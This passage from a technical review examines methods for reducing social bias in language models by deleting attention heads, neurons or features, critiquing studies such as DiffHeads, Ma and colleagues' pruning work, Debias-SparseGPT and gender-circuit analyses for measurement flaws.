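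This is a serious problem for DiffHeads because its two sets of answers come mostly from different prompts. In Alam's reproduction on Qwen, 48 of the 57 unfair answers came from the direct prompt, and 31 of the 43 fair answers came from the step-by-step prompt. A head that responds to the instruction to answer directly can therefore look like a bias head. Han and colleagues argue that asking every question in both styles matches the content of the two sets, but this doesn't balance the prompt styles between them.

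### Why the label and the group's name can't be separated

Using a single prompt would remove that problem but leave another. The table shows the 60 answers to the short-sentence prompt.

| Label | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The zero follows from the labelling rule, since an answer can't commit to men or women without naming them. The 12 arises because short refusals tend to reject the trait as a basis for comparison, with phrases such as "not determined by gender". The fairness label and the presence of a group's name therefore agree in 59 of 60 answers. A head that responds to the word "men" would get nearly the same scores as one that makes the model prefer men.

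Statistical adjustment doesn't help when two variables overlap this much. Length and the fairness label explained 55.0% of the variation in scores, while length and the group's name explained 53.4%. All three explained 55.8%. These differences are too small to favour either explanation, which is what Alam means by calling the bias reading "non-identifiable".

A refusal such as "Men are not more trustworthy than women" names both groups but is fair, so answers like it could separate naming a group from being biased. Alam measured the overlap between the two only for the short-sentence prompt. Longer refusals may name groups more often, so the problem could be milder with other prompts. Methods that score heads on matched sentence pairs, such as Jahan's ROBIN, avoid differences in length but still can't distinguish a head's response to the gendered word from its response to a stereotype.

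### Deleting the chosen heads

A head could cause bias even if its score doesn't measure it, so Alam also deleted the chosen heads. The original paper doesn't specify whether the reference direction v comes from the final layer or from the layer of the head being scored. Alam tried both, and the resulting sets of ten heads had only two in common.

| Model | Layer used for v | Unfair before | Unfair after | Changed to fair | Changed to unfair | Unclassifiable after, of 80 |
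|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen | Head's own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama | Head's own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama | Final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | – | – | 25 |

The unfairness rate rose in the first three rows. If the 66% reduction that Han and colleagues reported for Qwen had carried over to these questions, about 40 fewer answers would have been unfair. The last row shows the only apparent improvement, but Alam excluded it because 31% of the answers were unclassifiable.

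A test might show no improvement only because it can't detect changes. Alam therefore also deleted heads that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 8 refusals into choices on Qwen and 13 on Llama, and no answer changed in the other direction. Using the other reading of v gave largely different heads but a similar result. The test could evidently detect an effect of deleting ten heads.

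However, one of the supposed bias-head sets on Qwen also turned eight refusals into choices. Alam takes this as a sign that the score reflects refusal more than stereotypes. DiffHeads treats a refusal as a fair answer, so heads that help a model refuse any awkward question will look like fairness heads.

For comparison, Alam deleted ten random sets of heads from each model, matched by layer to the chosen set. Excluding sets that produced too many unclassifiable answers, unfairness rates ranged from 64.1% to 100% on Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% on Llama. Deleting one random set removed all 19 of Qwen's refusals, while deleting either of two others raised the number to 27. Comparison with a single random set, which is all that many studies report, can therefore make a method look good or bad by luck.

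But luck in choosing heads probably doesn't explain the original DiffHeads result. DiffHeads reduced unfairness on Llama by 29 points, while the best of Alam's usable random sets reduced it by about 10. The questions and judges differed, so the comparison is only rough.

Other studies have also found that a component can contain information about stereotypes but have little influence on the output. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, trained a classifier to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Zeroing the individual values that helped the classifier most barely changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes.

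The information may also be too widespread for deleting ten heads to remove it. Pearman and colleagues trained small networks to predict from a Qwen model's activations whether it would choose the stereotype, its opposite or "unknown". Outside the earliest layers, most networks predicted the choice well, even in layers where attention heads showed little preference for stereotyped words. The networks might also have picked up something other than bias, since they learned to predict the model's answer. For the same reason, Alam could not say what the heads' scores measured, but the scores were not concentrated in the late layers under any of the eight combinations of model, labelling rule and reference direction.

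### How broken answers become fair answers

The choice of denominator matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. One edit garbles 30% of the unfair answers and 30% of the fair ones. Another garbles 30 unfair answers and no fair ones. Neither edit makes the model refuse a question it used to answer.

| Model | Unfair | Fair | Garbled | Unfair share of all answers | Unfair share of readable answers |
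|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Garbles both kinds equally | 49 | 21 | 30 | 49% | 70% |
| Garbles only unfair answers | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 57% |

Dividing by all 100 answers counts every garbled answer as "not unfair", so both edits seem to make the model much fairer. Dividing by only the readable answers corrects this mistake for the first edit but not for the second, because the second edit's readable answers are no longer a representative sample.

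Both problems occurred in Alam's data. In an earlier test, deleting one random set of heads from Qwen reduced the number of unfair answers from 98 to 80 out of 100. But 18 answers became unclassifiable and only 2 were fair. Among classifiable answers, the unfairness rate fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%. Many of the failures were small, such as a doubled word in "People from the the north". Alam admits that he counted broken answers as an improvement in an earlier version of the analysis.

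The excluded Llama result is more like the second invented edit. The unfairness rate apparently dropped 12.7 points, from 70.8% to 58.2%, but the 58.2% leaves out 25 unclassifiable answers. It implies that 32 of the other 55 answers were unfair. If all the unclassifiable answers had been fair, the true rate would be 40%, and if all had been unfair, it would be 71%, about the same as before the edit. The data can't show which is closer to the truth, so the drop is not evidence of less bias. This edit was one of the two candidate versions of DiffHeads on Llama, and someone who looked only at the unfairness rate might well have deployed it.

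When Dasu and colleagues deleted random heads, they had already noticed that meaningless text scores as unbiased. The DiffHeads judge may have the same problem. It can only rate an answer "Fair" or "Unfair", so an answer that doesn't clearly choose a group could easily count as fair. Han and colleagues don't report how many answers were garbled, so some of the published reductions in bias could come from damage to the model.

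A refusal is a real answer, so it needs separate treatment from broken text. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes evaluations that track refusals separately and others that drop them before scoring. *Position* (2026) keeps refusals and evasive answers in every total. Either keeping or dropping refusals can be reasonable if the study states its rule, but dropping them would make no sense for DiffHeads, where refusing is the main way to be fair.

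### How far the audit goes

Alam chose heads using 60 questions, while Han and colleagues had 2,516. Alam also used models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which may affect the scores. The audit's labelling rules agreed with Alam's own labels for 86.7% of 120 sampled answers, but nobody else labelled the sample. Alam applied the rules only to the first 250 characters of each answer. Deleting the chosen heads more than doubled the average answer length, so the rules were less reliable for edited models. Alam estimates that correcting for this would make the edited models look slightly more unfair.

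Besides leaving v unclear, the original paper doesn't give the value of k, and its formula for choosing heads conflicts with its description in words. Alam did not check the reproduction against the original code, so a different reading of the paper might recover the published effect. Han and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the audit. For now, the audit is strong evidence that the DiffHeads scores don't identify bias, and weaker evidence that the published reduction was an error. It leaves open whether attention heads carry bias that a better method could find.

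Alam recommends several controls for studies of this kind:

- Rank the heads again using the same answers but a different division, such as long against short, and compare the two rankings.
- If another explanation fits, run an experiment that separates it from bias. The correlation of −0.950 shows why a correlation alone isn't enough.
- Delete at least ten random sets of heads matched to the chosen set, and report the full range of results.
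- Where possible, delete the complement set to check that the test can detect an effect.
- Check for broken text in the answers to the bias questions themselves, and state whether the denominator includes it.

The first control doesn't require running the model again if the researchers have saved the scores for each answer. To measure bias more directly, Alam suggests using the same prompt for fair and unfair answers, or comparing the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of answers. A fixed list would also keep differences in length and wording from affecting the scores.

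## Pruning neurons to reduce racial bias in advice

Ma and colleagues tested whether pruning (deleting) neurons or attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct would reduce racial bias in its advice. In their main test, a user wants to buy something from a named person and asks how many US dollars to offer first. The researchers checked whether pruning brought the offers for Black-associated and white-associated names closer together. When researchers label answers as fair or unfair instead, they can mistake a refusal or a garbled sentence for a fair answer. Asking for numbers avoided much of this problem.

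They used 32 first names strongly associated with Black Americans and 32 associated with white Americans. They ran each prompt 100 times, which gave 6,400 answers for each of ten products, including a chair, a car and a piano. They chose the ten products with the largest gaps from 30 candidates, so the starting bias is probably larger than for a typical purchase.

To compare products with very different prices, they used the standardised mean difference (SMD):

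SMD = (mean for Black-associated names − mean for white-associated names) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much the answers vary within each group. Before any edit, the average SMD was −0.59. If offers for a bicycle had a standard deviation of $50, this would mean that Black sellers were offered about $30 less than white sellers on average. If the offers also followed a bell curve, a random offer to a white seller would be higher than a random offer to a Black seller about 66% of the time.

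### How the method chooses neurons

Ma and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it contributes to its layer's output. They multiplied its activation at each word t by its outgoing weights, and added up the results over the prompt:

Sₙ = Σₜ activationₜ,ₙ × Wₙ

They averaged the scores over the names in each group and selected neurons in three steps:

1. Take the 40% of neurons with the highest scores for Black-associated names.
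2. Take the 35% with the highest scores for white-associated names.
3. Delete the neurons that are on the first list but not on the second.

The last step, a set difference, is meant to isolate neurons that matter only for Black-associated names, but in practice it is less selective. The first list is longer than the second by 5% of all neurons, so the method always deletes at least that many. Even if race made no difference and the two rankings were identical, it would delete every neuron ranked between 35% and 40%. Ma and colleagues also count units in the attention matrices as neurons, although the feed-forward blocks lost a larger share.

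Every Black-associated first name was paired with the surname Washington, and every white-associated one with Becker. A neuron that responds to the word "Washington", which is also the name of a city and a president, could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to race.

For attention heads, the score is the largest attention weight that any later word gives to the name. Ma and colleagues deleted the heads that ranked in the top 40 for Black-associated names but not in the top 5 for white-associated ones. This rule removes at least 35 of the 40 heads that attend most to Black-associated names, including any that attend almost as much to white-associated names. The researchers chose these cut-offs, and those for neurons, by testing many combinations for low bias and plausible answers.

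### Does the edit carry over to other prompts?

Ma and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which neurons to delete. The first used the neurons that the method selected for the test prompt itself, such as the piano prompt. The second used only the neurons selected for all nine other products. The third used only those selected for all nine prompts on other subjects, such as how many hours a week someone should set aside for pottery, or what hourly rate to offer for tax preparation.

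| Prompts used to choose | SMD after deleting neurons | SMD after deleting heads |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts on other subjects | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Deleting neurons worked better than deleting heads in every version. Deleting neurons identified on the same prompt almost eliminated the gap, though the average of +0.07 over ten products could include gaps in opposite directions that cancel out. Deleting neurons identified on other subjects reduced the gap by only 37%, and deleting heads identified on other subjects reduced it by 3%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context.

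The pattern fits that conclusion, but the three versions also delete different numbers of neurons. A neuron has to appear on nine lists to count as general, so the general sets are smaller. Ma and colleagues note that the version based on other subjects changed the model least. A smaller edit would probably have a smaller effect even if bias worked the same way everywhere. A fairer comparison would delete all the neurons listed for one other prompt, such as pottery, before asking about pianos. Deleting random sets of the same sizes would show how much of the reduction comes from the number of neurons deleted rather than which ones.

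As a second piece of evidence, Ma and colleagues report that only 12 to 16% of the neurons selected for a prompt on another subject were also on the list for a given product. This figure means little without the size of the lists, because two unrelated lists that each contained 14% of all neurons would overlap by 14% by chance.

The units of the answers may also explain part of the apparent difference between social contexts. The services prompts, like the purchase prompts, call for answers in dollars, and their lists overlapped most with the purchase lists. The activities prompts call for answers in hours, and their lists overlapped least with the purchase lists.

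A study of another method suggests that such details matter. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for a subspace that represents an applicant's race in Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, then replaced each applicant's values in that subspace with the average over four racial groups. A subspace learned from college admissions also worked for hiring, where it reduced their measure of racial differences from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised the acceptance rate by about 4 points. But when they presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. On a small Llama model, the edit did not meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting.

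In Gemma, the edit still worked when the task changed, but not when the layout changed. This supports Ma and colleagues' warning that edits may not generalise. It also suggests that "contexts" need not match the categories that people or laws use, such as finance and employment.

### A narrow check for damage

Ma and colleagues measured damage with the inlier ratio, the share of answers that contain a number within the unedited model's normal range. It stayed at 98% or above in every test. This rules out a model that stops giving numbers or offers millions of dollars for a car, but little else. They describe the range as the lowest to the highest answer across all prompt variations, so a price suited to a car could count as normal for a chair. A model that ignored the question and picked random prices within the range would get a perfect result on both measures, with an inlier ratio of 100%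 and an SMD near zero.

The paper did not report perplexity, MMLU or any other test of general ability, even though the version that worked best deleted at least 5% of the neurons. So it's unclear whether the edited model could still do tasks other than suggesting plausible prices.

Extra randomness could also lower the SMD without changing the gap in dollars, because it raises the standard deviation in the denominator. Ma and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the analysis with the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which one group's answers would have to move to match the other's. This distance can't be smaller than the gap between the two averages, however noisy the answers are. It showed a similar pattern, so noise is unlikely to explain the result.

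### Who should be responsible for the bias

Ma and colleagues argue from these results that legal responsibility for deployers, the companies that apply a model to a particular task, may be a necessary part of any effective approach. If a few neurons caused racial bias everywhere, the developer could delete them once and every user of the model would benefit. But if bias depends on the context, the developer would have to anticipate every use, whereas the deployer knows the task and has the relevant data.

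In Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable*, Nyarko, one of the study's four authors, says there are also "good reasons to hold developers accountable" for some of the harm, so this position does not exempt them.

The experiment is good evidence that somebody has to test the model on the task it will perform, because an edit works less well for pianos when it comes from prompts about pottery. The deployer is well placed to do that testing. The experiment is much weaker evidence that developers can't fix the problem. Ma and colleagues tested one way of deleting components in one model, for one pair of groups. A developer could instead change the training data, use a different kind of edit, or delete neurons chosen from hundreds of contexts. Even deleting neurons chosen from unrelated subjects removed over a third of the gap. Nadeem, Dras and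 Naseem, in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, propose switching neurons off and on again as the conversation changes, which a developer could in principle build into the model.

Deployers may also be unable to use the remedy. Stanford Law School gives the example of an online retailer that uses OpenAI's models to recommend products. A retailer that reaches a model only through the developer's servers can test the model's answers but can't delete its neurons.

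Ma and colleagues also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software that screens job applicants. The court refused to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must face claims over applicants its software screened out at other companies. A company like Workday is an intermediary between the developer of a general model and the employer, so choosing between developer and deployer doesn't settle who should pay. The experiment had no hiring prompts, although Stanford Law School's summary mentions hiring.

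Putting all the responsibility on deployers could make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an economic model in which a developer invests in a product's safety, a deployer then adds to it, and the two share the revenue. In a simplified example, each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which they split equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds.

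| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.1 and deployer 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

If the law sets a minimum of 1.8 for the deployer alone, the developer can stop investing, because the deployer has to make up the difference. The product ends up less safe than with no law. Setting minimums for both companies makes the product safer and leaves both better off. The drop in safety depends on the rule being weak, since a minimum above 2 for the deployer would raise safety in this example. Laufer and colleagues' result is a theoretical possibility, unsupported by data on bias. But it shows that knowing who can fix a problem most easily isn't enough to decide whom the law should target.

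### Deleting neurons without knowing which way they push

Neither of Ma and colleagues' scores takes account of whether a component raises or lowers the offer to a Black seller. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, show why this can matter. They deleted between 1 and 40 neurons from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They chose the neurons with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". A neuron's score is

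BiasScore = average over pairs of |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

The table shows the scores on BBQ's questions about religion. A positive score means that the model's wrong answers lean toward the stereotype, and a negative score means that they lean against it.

| Model | Neurons deleted | Bias when the answer is unknown | Bias when the text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
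| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

On the smaller model, deleting five neurons lowered one score and raised the other, and deleting 40 raised both. The results for race were similarly mixed. After Martra and colleagues deleted five neurons chosen for race, the smaller model no longer added a threat to shoot when it continued a story about a Black man and a police officer. But the same edit made it write that a Latino family's neighbours "started to hate them".

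Martra and colleagues blame the absolute value in the formula, which discards the sign of each difference. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of a stereotyped answer and another subtracts 2, for a net effect of 1. Both react strongly to the group, so both get a high BiasScore, but the result depends on which are pruned. Deleting both reduces the net effect to 0, deleting only the first reverses it to −2, and deleting only the second raises it to 3.

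Knowing the signs would allow a gentler edit. Multiplying the first neuron's contribution by two thirds would also bring the push to 0, and both neurons would keep working. Martra and colleagues propose this kind of reweighting as the next step, using prompts for which they know in advance which version produces the biased answer. The same logic could justify strengthening neurons that work against a stereotype. They haven't tested reweighting yet, and the sign of a change in activation won't be enough to show which way a neuron pushes the answer, because its effect also depends on its outgoing weights and on later layers. They point to earlier work on BERT by Voria and colleagues, who selected neurons by how much they pushed the model toward a specific stereotyped answer. Deleting one to three of those neurons consistently made that answer less likely.

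Some of the changes in the table may be noise. BBQ has 600 questions about religion in which the answer is unknown, so the fall from 5.33% to 3.67% is a net change of ten answers. Martra and colleagues report no confidence intervals and no comparison with pruning random sets of neurons. The largest change, on the 3B model, is harder to dismiss as noise, but it is one result out of many.

The edits did little general damage. The smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on five benchmarks, and its perplexity rose from 11.99 to at most 12.12. Martra and colleagues cite the 99.49% average for edits of up to 40 neurons, but it comes from four edits that deleted 5 or 20. They also infer that models process demographic groups and general knowledge in separable circuits. Deleting at most 20 of 131,072 neurons is weak evidence for this, because deleting 20 random neurons might do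 equally little harm, and broad benchmarks could miss a loss of factual knowledge about the groups.

### Adding a fairness term to compression

Engineers also prune models to make them smaller and faster, usually by deleting a quarter or half of the weights. This can make a model more biased. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) modifies SparseGPT, a standard compression method, to try to prevent this. SparseGPT works through the model one layer at a time, deletes the weights whose removal changes the layer's output least, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

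Their version uses pairs of sentences such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". Let X₀ and X₁ be the layer's inputs for the two sentences, W the original weights and W̃ the compressed ones. The method minimises

½‖WX₀ − W̃X₀‖² + ½‖WX₁ − W̃X₁‖² + ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − W̃(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first two terms keep the layer's output close to the original for each sentence. The third, the fairness term, keeps the difference between the two outputs close to the original difference, so if the method worked perfectly, the compressed model would be exactly as biased as the original. The term penalises a compressed model equally for treating the groups more alike and for treating them less alike.

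The main bias test, UnQover, consists of questions such as which of two people will fail a driving test, with no evidence either way. The right answer is always "not stated", and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model chooses it. Proskurina and colleagues score BBQ the same way. The table shows three of their nine models after compression deleted a quarter of each model's weights.

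| Model | Measure | Original | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | UnQover | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BBQ | 76.4% | 67.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 6.99 | 8.17 | 8.19 |
| Vicuna-7B | UnQover | 17.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | BBQ | 41.6% | 37.0% | 37.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | Perplexity | 6.92 | 7.66 | 7.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UnQover | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
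| Qwen2.5-7B | BBQ | 86.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 7.14 | 7.92 | 7.92 |

The fairness term barely affected fluency, changing perplexity by at most 0.15 across all nine models compared with plain SparseGPT. It raised the UnQover score on every model, although the gain was under one point on three of them. In the reported BBQ results, the score rose on five models and fell on four, although Proskurina and colleagues describe a consistent improvement there too.

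Llama's score doubled to 60.5%, which the objective can't explain, since it is designed to preserve the original model's behaviour. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama had low confidence in its original answers, so small changes could flip many of them. If so, the edit may mostly have made the model more likely to answer "not stated", which always earns credit on UnQover.

When compression deleted two of every four weights, the UnQover scores became misleading. With the fairness term, Llama's perplexity rose from 6.99 to 30.86 and its MMLU score fell to 24.6%, about the level of random guessing, yet its UnQover score rose slightly, from 30.1% to 31.6%. Vicuna's UnQover score nearly doubled, from 17.4% to 33.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 48.6% to 29.1%. UnQover questions have three possible answers, so random guessing scores about 33%, and any model that starts below that level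 can look fairer once compression has ruined it.

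## Can bias be removed without removing knowledge about groups?

An edit that stops a model from defaulting to "she" for a nurse removes a stereotype, but if it also stops the model from using "she" for a sister, it removes knowledge of English. Broad benchmarks like those in the pruning studies can easily miss this loss of knowledge. Reducing a model's awareness of groups may also make bias worse. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that alignment training, which is meant to make models follow human values, reduced their awareness of race and increased their implicit bias in word-association tests.

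Two recent studies disagree about whether an edit can remove stereotypes from a model while keeping its knowledge about groups. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, conclude that stereotypes and knowledge are independent enough for "surgical" debiasing. Veloso and Schütze conclude that they are severely entangled and that deleting neurons is an unreliable way to reduce bias.

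### Zeroing features and checking names

Shan and Mueller gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each one. In the first task, the words were first names and the labels were races or genders, which tested whether the model could still recognise groups. The second task used professions and had no right answers, so any consistent pattern counted as a stereotype. A third task asked for the education level that goes with each profession.

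They then zeroed sparse-autoencoder features, 100 per layer, which they chose in two ways. Attribution measures a feature's effect on the answer:

effect = log P(answer | feature as it is) − log P(answer | feature set to zero)

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect on the answer from gradients, raising the feature from zero to its actual value in small steps. Correlation measures how closely a feature's value tracks a label, such as whether the model called the person Asian, and ignores the feature's effect on the answer. Attribution should therefore find features that push the model toward its answer, while correlation should find features that respond to the group.

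Their bias score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers P lie from a reference distribution R:

KL = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / R(c)), summed over the labels c

For race and gender, the reference is an even split. The logarithm seems to have base 2, because one race score is 1.784, and the maximum for four groups with natural logarithms is 1.386. Each profession appears eight times. If the model answers "female" for a nurse all eight times, the score is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. The score falls to 0.46 with seven "female" answers, 0.19 with six, and 0 with four.

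| Features zeroed | Chosen by | Names labelled correctly | KL on professions | Change in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (race) | – | 94.9% | 0.910 | – |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | −23.1% |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | +11.1% |
| None (gender) | – | 87.3% | 0.686 | – |
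| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | −4.4% |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 | −3.5% |
| Gender of professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 | +0.6% |

Choosing components by attribution reduced racial bias by up to a third and lowered accuracy on names by two points. Choosing them by correlation made racial bias worse, and one version also lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. These results fit the earlier warning that a component can respond to a group without causing the biased answer.

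The gender result is much weaker than its 6.1% reduction suggests, because the reduction seems to come from about three changed answers out of 328. The average score across 41 professions fell by 0.042, which is a total fall of about 1.72. Three professions (cook, CEO and supervisor) account for 1.67 of that, with drops of 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54. A profession's score drops by 0.54 when one of eight identical answers changes, and by 0.59 when one of seven does.

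A test on ordinary sentences gives better evidence for gender. The test, Winogender, has 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the occupation. Zeroing gender features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, or 24 more correct answers, while the model got about three fewer of the other 480 right. This is what one would expect if the model relied less on stereotypes and kept its general ability. However, every way of choosing features gave a gain of 8.7 to 10 points, and random features weren't tested, so it isn't clear that the choice of features mattered.

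The reduction in racial bias is too large to come from a few answers, but it depends on the layout of the prompt. When the model had to write the label before the word, every race edit increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. The effect also varied by profession, as the divergence fell by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers but rose by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters.

It's also unclear what the zeroed features represent. The ones with the largest effects are active on dates, numbers, programming syntax and technical terms. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links it to particular groups. A simpler explanation is that these features help the model produce a formatted list of words, dashes and labels. Two other findings support this explanation. The results changed with the order of word and label, and edits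 chosen by attribution raised the perplexity of the model's output by an average of 30%, compared with 4% for edits chosen by correlation. A separate model, GPT-2 Large, scored the output, so perplexity here mostly reflects untidy formatting. But the best race edit raised perplexity by only 3.4%, so untidy output can't explain that edit's result.

### Prior collapse

For education, the reference distribution is the actual education of US workers in each profession, taken from government statistics. The ranking of the two ways of choosing features reversed here. Choosing them by attribution raised the divergence by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969, while choosing them by correlation lowered it by 30.7%, to 1.172.

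The cause of the increase was what Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". A model that can no longer use the details of a question falls back on whatever answer is most common in general, its prior. After the attribution edit, that answer was a bachelor's degree:

| Profession | Before | After attribution edit | After correlation edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75% bachelor's, 25% master's | 100% bachelor's | 12% high school, 38% bachelor's, 50% master's |
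| Counsellor | 25% bachelor's, 75% master's | 86% bachelor's, 14% high school | – |
| Lawyer | 100% doctoral | – | 29% bachelor's, 29% master's, 43% doctoral |

The correlation edit spread the answers out, which brought them closer to the statistics on average but not necessarily for every profession. American lawyers normally need a professional doctorate, so the original answer for lawyers was probably better than the edited one.

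Education is also a useful check on whether the race and gender edits remove real knowledge, such as the fact that lawyers study longer than cashiers. Zeroing the features that attribution chose for the gender of professions raised the education divergence by 34%, from 1.692 to 2.266, and reduced gender bias by 3.5%. The equivalent race edit raised the education divergence by 19%. Both edits had passed the names test. The edits based on names, which reduced bias the most, have no reported education score.

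The edits weren't specific to their targets either. Zeroing the education features chosen by attribution reduced gender bias by 9.7%, more than zeroing any set of gender features in the table did, so the reduction may come from general disruption to the model.

### Whether an even split is the right target

The uniform reference counts a model as unbiased only if it labels half of all nurses male and a quarter of them Asian. A model that matched the true shares would therefore score as biased. Suppose a country is 60% white, 20% Hispanic, 13% Black and 7% Asian, and every profession has the same mix. A model that labelled professions in those proportions would have a divergence of 0.44, almost half of Gemma's original score, even though no group is over- or under-represented in any profession.

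An even split is defensible if the model has to guess the race of an unknown janitor, because using the makeup of the profession would mean judging a person by group statistics, which violates demographic parity. But the prompt contains only the word "janitor", so it could just as well be a question about which group does this job most often. Wang and colleagues' tests of difference awareness include questions of that kind, and a model that always moved toward an even split would get them wrong. Under this score, losing one kind of knowledge about groups therefore counts as a reduction in bias.

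For education, a model counts as fair if it matches labour statistics, whereas for gender the reference is an even split. A model that calls seven out of eight nurses female scores 0.46 against the even split, but it would have looked nearly perfect if the gender reference had also come from labour statistics.

Another problem is that Gemma always wrote its most likely label, so a model that is 55% sure that a nurse is female may write "female" eight times out of eight, just like a model that is 95% sure. Any variation among the eight answers comes from the other words in the list. An edit could therefore greatly weaken a stereotype without changing the score, or lower the score by making the model more sensitive to the other words. Comparing the labels' probabilities would avoid this.

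### Stereotyped and factual gender share circuits

Veloso and Schütze compared probabilities. Their benchmark, GKnow, separates factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, from stereotypical gender, which is only a social association. A model should continue "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" because sisters are female. If it continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", it has used a stereotype. Other prompts require the model to state a gender directly, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is?" Veloso and Schütze count the gender associated with a name as factual, but acknowledge that this can be inaccurate.

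They first looked for the circuit behind each kind of prediction in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. A circuit is a small part of the network that can do a task almost alone. It consists of connections, each of which carries the output of one head or feed-forward block to a later one. They found the circuits in three steps:

1. Pair each prompt with a version that has the opposite gender.
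2. Estimate how much the answer would change if a single connection carried the values from the other version.
3. Keep the connections with the largest effects, in batches of 10,000, until the circuit recovers at least 80% of the model's performance.

One way to measure the overlap between two circuits is to divide the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 10,000 connections each that share 5,000 have an overlap of 5,000/15,000, or 0.33. When Llama had to name a gender, the circuits for factual nouns such as "sister" and for stereotyped words such as "nurse" had an overlap of 0.42 for connections and 0.84 for components.

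These numbers need careful interpretation. The measure depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a small circuit that lies entirely inside one ten times larger has an overlap of only 0.1. Some of the similarity may also come from the method, because the opposite version of a prompt usually contained the same replacement words, "woman" or "male", for both factual nouns and stereotyped words.

Cross-task faithfulness is a more direct test. It measures how much of the model's normal performance on one task the circuit for another task recovers. The circuit for naming a gender from a stereotype fully recovered performance at naming a gender from a pronoun, as in "She identifies as". In the other direction, the pronoun circuit recovered only 42% of performance on stereotypes, while the circuit for factual nouns recovered 71%. The stereotype circuit may simply be larger and so able to do more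 tasks, but disabling all of it would probably also disable much of the factual knowledge.

### What deleting gender neurons does

A shared circuit could still contain some neurons used only for stereotypes. To find out, Veloso and Schütze ranked neurons by their effect on stereotyped answers, with nearly the same gradient method used for the attribution scores above, and set the top 50 to zero. They tested the models on GKnow, StereoSet and DiFair, Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar's benchmark of sentences with and without clues to a person's gender.

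| Measure | Llama, no edit | Llama, edited | Olmo, no edit | Olmo, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow: stereotyped answer preferred | 78.8% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 66.3% |
| GKnow: factual answer preferred | 100% | 89.6% | 98.9% | 93.4% |
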